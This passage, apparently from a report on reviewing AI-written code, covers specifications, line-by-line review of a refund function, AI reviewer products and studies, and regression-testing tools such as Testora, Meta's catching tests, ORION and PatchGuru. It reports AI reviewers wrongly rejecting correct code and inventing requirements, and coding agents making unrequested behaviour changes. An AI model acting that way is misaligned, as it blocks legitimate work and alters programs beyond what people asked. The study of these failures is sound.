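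The simulated client always knew the answer, which real clients often don't, and never lost patience. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that excess questions can take a user effort to answer without improving the result. *CONTRA* (2026) tries to select only questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, such as whether failed refunds count toward the limit, and to leave out questions like what to name a variable. On a benchmark of programming problems, CONTRA found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands did with the same underlying model, and it better balanced finding them with avoiding unnecessary ones.

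### The case for and against fuller specifications

Some teams go further and write a full specification before the agent starts, which is called spec-driven development. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for spec-driven development, and analysed online discussions and 266 public repositories.

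Most practitioners found that specifications made agents more reliable. Several also found that drafting one with an agent clarified their own intentions, because the draft showed them how the agent had interpreted those intentions and what they still had to decide. A bad draft can reveal a misunderstanding just as well as a good one, provided that someone reads it.

Most of the interviewees who used such tools but didn't build them read specifications only in part or had other agents review them, and nearly all the interviewees verified the code mainly with tests that agents had written. A team that works this way can end up with a specification, a program and a test suite all based on the same unchecked guess about what the code should do.

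Agents' first drafts of planning documents may need review. Abdo and Brom studied their own workflow, in which a second agent checked each planning document against a fixed list of defects. That agent reported at least one blocking defect in the first version of 15 of 20 documents. Because a language model made those judgements and the study had no control group, the figure is weak evidence of how often the defects would have led to wrong code.

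Practitioners mostly skipped specifications for small tasks and bug fixes, where the document could be more work than the change. Those who used them could not separate the effect of the specifications from that of models improving over the same period. After months of use, one team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

Specifications also become outdated, especially if they describe how the code should work as well as what it should do. In the repositories, 77.6% of specifications included such implementation details, and 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded commit. Some of those files recorded finished changes and didn't need updating, but a later agent may still read an old one as a current instruction.

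*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of generated code, since an error in the specification reaches every program that an agent generates from it. That supports reviewing the specification first, but it is a weak reason to skip the code, because GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the freelance tasks even with the complete requirements.

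## Reviewing a change by reading it against its purpose

Once a reviewer has a list of what a change must do, they can check the patch against it by reading. For each requirement, they look for the lines that satisfy it. Then, for each edit in the patch, they look for a requirement that explains it. Finally, they read the code outside the diff that calls the changed code or stores or uses its data.

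Both directions are necessary, because a reviewer who starts from the diff can easily overlook something the agent never wrote, and one who starts from the list may never look at an edit that the list doesn't mention.

Starting from the list of requirements can reveal one that no code in the change implements. Sometimes the existing program already fulfils it, but the reviewer has to confirm that, because agents wrongly assume it does. The Navidrome agent, for example, relied on a playlist check that covered only changes to the tracks.

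Starting from the diff can reveal code that no requirement calls for. Some of this code is harmless support, such as an import, but some changes behaviour that nobody asked to change, as in the Commons Compress patch that rewrote relative links as absolute paths. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One developer regularly finds unneeded additions in AI-written code and asks the author, "do we mean to do that?", and the answer is often no.

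Reading in either direction can reveal code that contradicts a requirement. This is usually the easiest problem to settle, because the reviewer can point to a line of code and a sentence in the requirement that cannot both be right.

### The refund change, line by line

The agent's first refund function looked like this:

```python
1  def refund(charge, amount):
2      if amount > charge.amount:
3          raise RefundError("refund exceeds charge")
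4      payments.send_refund(charge.id, amount)
5      charge.refunded += amount
```

A reviewer who looks for the lines behind each required statement gets this result:

| Required statement | Relevant lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After a refund of 60 on a charge of 100, another refund of 60 fails | None | Requirement with no code |
| A rejected refund sends no money and does not add to the recorded total | Line 3 stops the function before lines 4 and 5 | Fulfilled |
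| A refund of 100 on a fresh charge succeeds, and so does a refund of 40 after one of 60 | Line 2 lets both through | Fulfilled |

To refuse the second refund of 60, the function has to check how much the shop has already refunded before it sends more money. Line 2 compares only the new amount with the charge, and line 5 just updates the recorded total after the payment has gone out, so earlier refunds never affect the decision.

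A reviewer who skims the patch for something about totals will see `charge.refunded` and may mark the requirement as met. It is safer to identify the values the decision depends on and check that the code reads them first.

Line 5 also looks odd because it keeps a running total that nothing else in the function uses. Another part of the program may need the total, or the agent may have meant to use it in the condition and didn't.

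If the agent had written `charge.refunded + amount >= charge.amount`, there would be code for the first statement, but the function would refuse a full refund of 100, which contradicts the third statement.

### Following the code beyond the diff

Suppose the agent corrects the condition. The function now satisfies the whole list, but the shop could still pay back too much. The code that cancels orders might call `payments.send_refund` directly and bypass the limit. A caller might load the charge from the database and never save the new total, so the next refund starts from zero again. Or a caller might catch every `RefundError` and tell the staff member the refund went through.

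None of this code is in the diff. To find it, the reviewer searches the repository for every call to `refund` and `send_refund`, and for every place that reads or writes `charge.refunded`. They also check that something calls the new code. In Flipt, the agent's `validate` method looked complete, but the program never ran it.

Such effects can be much larger than the change. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to a mail product. The fix solved the reported problem but broke the way everyone views mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after merging it.

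### What AI reviewers get to read

An AI reviewer can check a change against its purpose only if it has access to the relevant material. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its Codex agent. According to the paper, most earlier attempts gave the model only the diff, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is the fastest method, but a reviewer that sees only the refund function cannot find the order-cancelling code.

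OpenAI then gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. In the company's own evaluation, people judged review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. This version caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

Trębacz and colleagues distinguish between checking code while a model is being trained and reviewing it for users. During training, the checker can receive extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions strictly. A deployed reviewer often has an incomplete specification, and OpenAI wants it to avoid claiming too much about what the developer intended. This caution is sensible, but it probably makes the reviewer less likely to report a missing requirement, since such a report is always a claim about intent.

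### Several agents and a filter

A single-pass reviewer reads what it receives and writes its comments in one go. An agentic reviewer can open more files, search for callers and run commands before it comments. Some products divide this work among several agents.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes one such product, which the company launched in 2026. A team of agents examines each pull request in parallel, with more agents assigned to larger changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem. A further step checks the suspected problems against what the code does, removes false alarms and duplicates, and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. Humans still decide whether to approve the pull request.

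The filter matters because several agents looking for faults will produce more false alarms as well as more real findings. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* says that another of the company's review modes independently reproduces and verifies every finding before reporting it. This works for errors that a reviewer can demonstrate by running the code, but a reviewer can confirm a missing requirement this way only if it already knows what the program should have done.

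Other developers divide the work by method. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a code review agent and a separate quality-assurance agent, both of which run automatically on each pull request. A third model scores the coding agent's work in progress and can stop a run that looks likely to fail.

A checklist can make a review more systematic. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the documentation generator) had a language model write its own version of a change and compared it with the code that the project eventually merged. It turned the differences into a checklist of points that a review should raise, such as missing error handling or a departure from the project's naming conventions. It used these checklists to train and grade reviewers, and penalised excessive length during training because a review may cover more points just by being longer.

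A checklist made this way shows how one solution differs from another, so some items have little to do with the request. The list of required statements would be better for finding semantic errors, but somebody has to write it for each change.

### When a reviewer should stay silent

Reviewers also differ in how sure they must be before they comment. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer reports) in exchange for higher precision (the share of its reports that are right), because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment like this:

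`P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm`

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to losing twenty minutes. A comment is then worth posting only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. A reviewer that suspects a missing requirement may be less sure than that, because the missing code could be in another pull request or the team could have dropped the requirement. In that case it wouldn't post the comment, and the author wouldn't know that it had suspected a problem.

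OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance through their instructions. For a change to code that moves money, a team might reasonably ask to see the doubtful findings too.

### What the companies report about their own reviewers

Most available figures on these deployed products come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced Code Review. The system found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

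OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. The 52.7% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's much higher figure because the two companies count ignored comments differently. An ignored comment lowers OpenAI's figure, but Anthropic counts it as acceptable unless someone marks it as wrong.

Neither measure includes the errors the reviewer missed. The individual cases show more about what these tools can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken the login system of a production service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. In another, the reviewer was checking a change to the storage software TrueNAS and found an old bug in the adjacent code. The bug erased stored encryption keys at every synchronisation, and a person reading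 only the changed lines would probably have missed it.

### One model reviewing another's code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether review by a second model improves the result. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both wrote a Python program for each of 116 recent competitive-programming problems of medium and hard difficulty. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the program but could not run anything. It returned either the original program or a corrected version, and the researchers then ran the returned program against hidden tests.

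| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs corrected | Programs newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review considerably improved GPT-5.5's programs, whichever model did the reviewing. Claude's reviews did not improve Claude's own programs, and GPT-5.5's reviews made them worse. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a moving median with one that failed. In another, it deleted a range check that its own program needed for an edge case.

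One of Claude's corrections only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading the code, and didn't change the program's logic. The paper doesn't report how many others were of this kind.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the two models as reviewers. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, so it could help GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5.5 could help it, and GPT-5.5 had only ten failures to correct in Claude's programs. Xiang and colleagues also note that the reviewer had to submit a whole program every time, which may have encouraged needless rewriting, and they suggest first asking it whether the draft needs any change. Reviewers that only write comments do less direct damage, because the author can reject a bad suggestion.

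Competitive programming problems also come with a clear specification, which most repositories lack. Each problem defines the input, the limits and the correct output, and hidden tests check solutions against that definition. The reviewer doesn't have to work out whether failed refunds count toward a total, or search thousands of files for other callers of the changed function. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can find and repair faults when it knows what the program should do, but gives little evidence about how well it can review a patch whose purpose is partly unknown.

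### Rejecting correct code

A model may not review code fairly even when it is given the requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python problems from three benchmarks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement, without letting the models run it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix.

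The models often rejected correct solutions. These are the shares that two of them wrongly rejected on the two larger benchmarks:

| | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |

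All five models wrongly rejected more correct code on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for both an explanation and a fix than with the shortest prompt. Asking for an explanation alone did not always have this effect. Having to supply a fix may make a model search harder for faults, which could also explain some of the working programs that GPT-5.5 broke.

The longer prompts caught more faulty code but also led to many more rejections of correct code. On MBPP, they reduced the number of faulty solutions that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but increased the number of correct solutions it rejected from 184 to 451.

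Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 explanations that models gave for wrongly rejecting code. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In 14.1% it added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13.2% it claimed a boundary error that did not exist, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A human reader would have to take most of these objections seriously, because they look like reports of semantic errors.

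The models could also correctly reject faulty code but misdiagnose the fault. When they did reject faulty code under the longest prompt, they nearly always described the right symptom, such as a wrong result, but named the right type of fault in only 38 to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. An author who trusts a wrong diagnosis may make the wrong repair.

These rates probably overstate the problem for current products. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, none could read a repository or run code, and it may be possible to read some tasks in a way that makes the "correct" solution wrong.

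Jin and Chen propose two kinds of remedy. The first is to make the reviewer quote the exact requirement that the code violates, give an input that shows the violation, and separate possible risks from confirmed faults. For the refund function, a good finding would be: "The request says that total refunds may never exceed the charge. On a charge of 100, two refunds of 60 both succeed." The author can check that in a minute, whereas "the refund logic is incomplete" is too vague to check. Jin and Chen did not test this remedy.

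The second, which they did test, uses the reviewer's fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program, a filter runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o derives from the task. The filter overturns the rejection if only the original passes, or if both versions pass and behave the same, which means the fix was unnecessary. If only the fixed version passes, the rejection stands.

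Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced wrongful rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of faulty programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

In a real repository, the filter could do more harm, because it relies on tests to decide whether a rejection is correct. The shop's tests make only single refunds, so the agent's function and a properly corrected one behave identically on them and both pass. Unless one of the extra tests makes two refunds, the filter would overturn a correct rejection and approve the faulty change. It is least reliable for errors the tests miss, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to find by reading.

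### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

A reviewer is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code, as Codex, and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. They consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer is still effective on code written by the same model.

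They also tested the reviewer on known problems from OpenAI's codebase. It found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. The reviewer and Codex may share blind spots, or the known problems in Codex's code may have been harder to find. All the known problems came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had then confirmed, so the test left out the worst cases, the errors that the earlier reviewer missed.

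Xiang and colleagues' results show that a model can find many of its own mistakes when the specification is complete. GPT-5.5 corrected 21 of its 33 failed programs, and Claude corrected 26 of the same 33. The two models did equally well on Claude's ten failures.

Having a different model review the change may not help when the request leaves out a condition the code must meet. In the DevIntent pilot, Claude and GPT-4.1 consistently missed unstated conditions on the same 25 problems. Either model would probably have approved most of the other's solutions to those problems if it had reviewed them against the same short request.

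An AI reviewer can also adopt a misreading of the request from the writer's description, so it too should list the requirements from the original request before it sees the patch. None of these studies measured how much that would help.

### The load on human reviewers

Human reviewers can ask the requester what they meant, and they may know things about the business that no model has been given. But they have less and less time for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

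The company roughly reached the goal in ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The reviews changed as well:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
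| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still have no comments, but that seems less likely with twice the load.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures miss many defects. Somebody has to notice a semantic error before anyone can reverse it, and a refund limit that fails only on the second refund could go unnoticed for months.

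*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source repositories for AI research and development. Pull requests with signs of AI authorship were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per line of changed code fell for all pull requests.

Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce maintainers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each.

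Newman and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 2,590 developers at the same company in the summer of 2026. Most respondents thought that AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. But those who used it for reviewing found it slightly harder, on average, to keep up with the volume. The researchers suspect that a heavy load leads people to adopt the tools, so this is not evidence that the tools made keeping up harder.

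In the survey, 56% of respondents also agreed that they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. Forty percent had seen an increase in subtly incorrect code, and 26% had seen a decrease. Finally, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it had become less common.

Descriptions have improved, however. Only 20% of respondents said that descriptions now lack needed context more often, while 47% said less often. But 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own change, and 26% said less often. An agent can write a full description of a change that its human author has never understood, so the author may be unable to answer a reviewer's questions even when the description is good.

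Newman and colleagues recommend that developers read an AI review of their change and revise the code before asking a colleague to look at it. This would catch some errors earlier. It would also show the findings to the person who gave the agent its task, who is more likely than a colleague to know whether a missing requirement matters.

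## Running the old and new code to find unintended behaviour

A reviewer reading a change has to predict what the code will do, but a tool can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results to find behavioural differences. Most changes are meant to cause some differences, so the tool then has to determine whether the purpose of the change explains each one.

Suppose again that the agent had written `charge.refunded + amount >= charge.amount`, which wrongly refuses a full refund. The shop's old code paid out everything. On a fresh charge of 100, the two versions behave like this:

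| Input | Old version | New version | Does the request explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 50 | Pays | Pays | No difference |
| Refund of 150 | Pays | Refuses | Yes, the total would exceed the charge |
| Refund of 100 | Pays | Refuses | No |

The refund of 100 exposes the error even though nobody specified the correct result for it. The old version's output is the expected result, since the request gives no reason to change it. This is the regression oracle with an exception for behaviour the request was meant to change.

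### Testora

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, describes Testora, a tool that checks pull requests to Python libraries in three steps.

Testora first asks a language model to write tests. The model receives the diff and the names of the changed functions, and writes ten ordinary uses and ten corner cases that might behave differently after the change. Testora asks twice, once with the full diff and once with only the changes to the main source code, and collects up to 40 tests. It discards any test that calls the library's internal functions, because users would not call them.

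Testora then builds the project from before and after the change and runs each test on both builds. It compares everything the test prints, including error messages. If a test crashes on both versions, Testora drops it, because the test has probably misused the library. It reruns the tests that show a difference, to rule out chance, and shortens them by removing lines from the end for as long as the difference remains.

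Finally, a language model classifies each remaining difference. It gets the test, both outputs, the library's documentation, and the pull request's title, description, discussion, commit messages and diff. It answers five questions:

1. Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of formatting or the wording of a message?
2. Is it likely to come from randomness?
3. Does the test use only the library's public functions?
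4. Does it pass inputs that the documentation allows?
5. Does the new output match what the developer intended?

Testora reports the difference only if all five answers point to a real, unintended change.

One of the errors Testora found was in SciPy, a library for scientific computing. A pull request added support for more types of array to `differential_entropy`, a function that estimates how unpredictable a set of numbers is. For the same list of 14 whole numbers, the result changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Supporting more array types should not change the result, so Testora reported the difference. The developers had merged the pull request without noticing the error, and they later confirmed and fixed it.

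In another SciPy pull request, a function's result changed from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438. The pull request was meant to improve numerical precision, according to its description, so Testora classified this difference as intended.

Across four libraries, Testora found 19 regressions that developers had missed when they merged the changes. Thirteen were still in the code, and Pradel reported them. By March 2025, the developers had confirmed ten of them and fixed eight. Testora also found 11 pull requests that had fixed a bug by accident. One was meant to speed up a function in Pandas, a data analysis library, but it also stopped a crash when a column contained missing values. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost less than a cent in model fees.

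The method depends heavily on the tests it generates. In a separate run on 525 pull requests, Testora found a behavioural difference in only 100, and in none of the 160 from the machine-learning library Keras. Some of the remaining pull requests probably changed nothing a user could observe, but others may have changed behaviour only for inputs that no test tried.

Testora also takes the purpose of a change from the pull request. If an agent described its work as "refunds must now be smaller than the charge", the model would probably classify the refused refund of 100 as intended. A team that uses such a tool on agents' changes should give it the original request as well.

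### Why precision falls when errors are rare

To test the classifier, Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, 139 as intended and 25 as unintended. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the classifier had 58% precision and 60% recall, so it found about 15 of the 25 unintended differences and wrongly flagged about 11 of the 139 intended ones.

Splitting the decision into five questions greatly improved precision. When the same model was asked only whether the difference was intended, it caught 91% of the unintended differences, but precision fell to 24% because it also flagged about half of the intended differences as unintended.

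Testora's 60% recall is measured only on differences that a test had already exposed, so its recall for all regressions must be lower. The unintended differences also include accidental fixes, so a correct report doesn't always indicate a bug.

Precision would change in a project with a different share of unintended differences, even if the classifier worked just as well. The table assumes that it still flags 60% of unintended differences and 8% of intended ones:

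| Share of differences that are unintended | Unintended differences flagged, per 1,000 differences | Intended differences flagged, per 1,000 differences | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, as in the labelled set | 91 | 67 | 58% |
| 5% | 30 | 75 | 29% |
| 1% | 6 | 78 | 7% |

As the code improves, there are fewer real errors to find, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. A tool like this therefore becomes more annoying, and is most useful on code that often goes wrong.

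In *PatchGuru*, Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026) later ran Testora with the newer model GPT-5-mini on 400 merged pull requests from the same four libraries. Seven of its 22 warnings were correct (32%). Unintended differences may have been rarer in this sample, but using a different model and different people to judge the warnings could also have lowered the figure.

### Testing for mistakes that a change might contain

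Harman and colleagues distinguish between generated tests that harden and those that catch. A hardening test passes on the current code and protects it against future mistakes. A catching test is meant to fail on a proposed change, revealing a mistake before anyone merges the change.

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, generates catching tests for changes that it considers high-risk. Its method uses the purpose of the change before it writes any tests:

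1. A language model infers the purpose from the code, the title and the summary.
2. It lists what could go wrong when somebody tries to achieve that purpose.
3. For each risk, it builds a faulty version of the old code that contains the mistake.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty version.
5. The system runs these tests on the actual change. A test that fails there is a candidate catch.

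In the refund task, one risk is that the new limit also blocks full refunds. The faulty version would be the old code with an added check that refuses a refund equal to the charge. A test that refunds 100 on a charge of 100 passes on the old code and fails on the faulty version. It also fails on the agent's code, which has a `>=` condition, so it catches the real mistake.

Here, the inserted faults guide the writing of new tests, whereas mutation testing uses them to evaluate existing tests. The real mistake can differ from an imagined one, as long as the same test detects both.

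Meta also tried a simpler method that ignores the purpose. It treats the change itself as the fault and looks for tests that pass before it and fail after it. As a baseline, the researchers generated ordinary tests from the old code without using the change at all:

| Method | Tests generated | Changes tested | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and risks | 811 | 617 | 49 (7.9%) |
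| Change treated as a fault | 1,621 | 654 | 26 (4.0%) |
| Ordinary tests of the old code | 4,499 | 1,185 | 43 (3.6%) |

The method that used the change's purpose caught something in nearly twice the share of changes that the simpler method did, with half as many tests. Of the study's 22,126 tests, 13,001 were by-products of an older system meant to write hardening tests, and only 0.2% of those were candidate catches.

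A candidate catch shows that behaviour changed, but the author often intended the change, and sometimes the test itself is wrong. Engineers at Meta read 600 candidate catches to find typical false alarms. Many tests failed because the language model had written a faulty mock. Others required data in a particular order or a certain number of calls to a function.

Meta turned these patterns into rules that filter out false alarms automatically. The rule about counting calls could also filter out warnings about real bugs, because a test sometimes has to count calls to catch a bug. In the example from Ning and colleagues, counting was the only way to detect that a payment function had called the bank once too often.

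Other rules pick out differences that are likely to be unintended, and several of these rules depend on the purpose of the change. For example, if the author says a change only reorganises code, removes unused code or adds logging, any difference in existing behaviour is suspicious.

Language models also scored the candidates, and discarding the lowest-scoring ones cut human review work by about 70%. More than 98% of the discards were correct, but Becker and colleagues point out that almost all candidates are false alarms, so a filter that discarded everything would also look accurate. They believe the filter discarded no real bugs, but this is harder to establish than its accuracy.

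Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team sent engineers 41 enquiries about their changes. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of these bugs would have caused serious failures in production. This 19.5% rate applies to cases that people had judged worth asking about, on changes already flagged as risky, so the share of real bugs among all candidate catches was probably much lower.

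Engineers could answer the enquiries quickly because each one described in a chat message how the behaviour had changed and asked whether this was intended, without showing the test. They needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so Meta can tolerate more false alarms. The same approach should suit people who supervise agents, because they can answer a question such as "Should a full refund now fail?" without having read the patch.

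### Lists of what should change and what should stay the same

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents ORION, which writes down a change's purpose in more detail before testing. For each changed function, a language model lists the behaviour that must stay the same and the behaviour that should change, like the list of checkable statements for the refund task. It also looks for risky edits, such as a removed parameter or a different default value.

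ORION writes up to 24 tests for the items on these lists, then up to 40 more for items that no test covers yet. It runs them all on both versions. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model compares the remaining differences with the lists. ORION flags the whole pull request if it finds a single violation.

The paper's main example comes from yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. A pull request was meant to deal with Patreon posts whose embedded Vimeo video no longer worked. It added a check that the video's address was valid, but passed the address in a form the check could not handle. The check therefore always failed, and the program rejected videos it had previously downloaded.

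ORION's list of behaviour the change should preserve included posts with working videos, so ORION tested one. The test passed before the change and failed after it. A tool focused only on broken videos would not have written this test.

However, that test failed with an error about a missing object, not a rejected address. The test seems not to have set up everything the new check needed, in which case it would have failed even if the check had been correct. ORION correctly flagged the pull request, but possibly because of a failure unrelated to the mistake in the check.

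Fu and colleagues also removed parts of ORION to see which mattered. When ORION generated tests directly from the diff instead of the lists, recall fell from 64% to 26%. When it still used the lists to write tests but left them and the purpose out of the final judgement, recall fell only to 61%. Knowing the purpose helped mainly in choosing what to test, which fits Meta's result.

### What an F1 score of 0.61 means

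To measure ORION's accuracy, Fu and colleagues built RegBench-Py, a benchmark of 154 pull requests to Python projects. According to the projects' developers, 77 of the pull requests had caused a regression. The other 77 counted as clean because no bug fix had touched the same lines within a year and two researchers found no evidence of a regression.

They compared tools by their F1 scores, calculated as follows:

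`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

ORION did best with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, reaching a precision of 0.5904, a recall of 0.6364 and an F1 of 0.6125. That F1 was the highest of any tool the researchers ran on the full benchmark.

A tool that flagged every pull request would have scored higher. Half of the pull requests contain regressions, so its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667, even though its warnings would not help a team distinguish regressions from clean pull requests. F1 does not count clean pull requests that a tool correctly leaves unflagged, so on a balanced set it favours tools that flag a lot.

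The underlying counts, which follow from the published precision and recall, are more informative:

| | Regressions flagged (of 77) | Clean pull requests flagged (of 77) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 77 | 77 | 0.667 |
| ORION with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 | 34 | 0.613 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 0.525 |
| Testora with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 16 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked directly | 14 | 5 | 0.292 |

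ORION found more regressions than Claude Code but raised more than twice as many false alarms. If one pull request in 20 caused a regression, about 11% of Claude Code's warnings and about 7% of ORION's would be correct. A team would have to decide whether finding the extra regressions is worth checking more false alarms.

ORION's count of 49 also overstates how many of the reported regressions it found. Two researchers compared its tests with the regressions that developers had reported, and the evidence related at least partly to the reported regression in only 38 of the 49 cases. In the other 11, ORION had flagged the pull request because of something else. Its F1 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.048.

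In a field study, ORION checked 1,459 recently merged pull requests from four projects and gave 28 warnings. Nine no longer applied because later changes had removed the behaviour. Among the other 19, the researchers identified nine apparent bugs, and maintainers confirmed eight. One was in NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, where a function that matches the points of one network with those of another had started returning its matches in the wrong direction.

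ORION's record in the field study looks much better than its benchmark result. If it had flagged clean pull requests as often as it did on RegBench-Py, it would have given more than 600 warnings. Either the field study applied a stricter standard to warnings or its changes were far easier to judge. Nobody counted the regressions that ORION missed among the 1,459 changes, so the study doesn't measure recall.

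### When both versions are wrong

The agent's original condition, `amount > charge.amount`, ignores earlier refunds. On a charge of 100, the two versions behave like this:

| Input | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of 150 | Pays | Refuses |
| Two refunds of 60 | Pays both | Pays both |

The request explains the first difference. The second row shows no difference at all, although it contains the error.

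Testora would have nothing to classify, because the old and new code handle the second refund the same way. Meta's method keeps only tests that pass on the old code, so it would discard a test that expects the second refund to fail. ORION might well list "a second refund of 60 now fails" as a behaviour that should change, and write a test for it. But that test would give the same result on both versions, which ORION's rules treat as clean, so it would not report the error either.

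Comparing the behaviour of the old and new code finds changes that nobody asked for, but it cannot find a requested change that the agent failed to make. For example, a patch that did nothing would produce no differences.

Le-Cong and colleagues designed their tool, PatchGuru, to overcome this limitation. It also runs both versions, but it first writes assertions that state how their results should be related. (An assertion is a line of code that makes a test fail if a condition is false.) If a change should make a function return one more than before, for example, the assertion is:

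```python
assert new_f(x) == old_f(x) + 1
```

This fails if the new function returns the same value as the old one. For the refund task, PatchGuru could assert that the old version accepts two refunds of 60 and that the new version refuses the second. The agent's code would fail the second half.

The paper describes a real case from Marshmallow, a library that checks and converts data. Its address checker rejected the addresses of local files, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`, because they contain no host name. A pull request was meant to make it accept them. PatchGuru used the linked issue to generate a correct assertion that the old version rejects such an address and the new one accepts it.

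It then broadened its assertions to cover other inputs, including an address that began with `FILE://` in capitals. Both versions rejected this address, so comparing them would have shown no difference. The test failed and revealed a bug because the assertion required the new version to accept the address.

On the same 400 pull requests, 24 of PatchGuru's 39 warnings were correct (62%), compared with 7 of Testora's 22. Of those 24 warnings, 17 identified bugs in the code, and the other seven identified inaccurate descriptions of code that behaved well. Twelve of the bugs were previously unknown and still present, and maintainers confirmed all of them. PatchGuru found 22 problems that Testora missed, and Testora found five that PatchGuru missed, so the two methods complement each other.

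PatchGuru had 15 false alarms. Eight came from unrealistic inputs, such as badly made mocks or values that the rest of the program would never pass to the function. Three came from wrong assertions.

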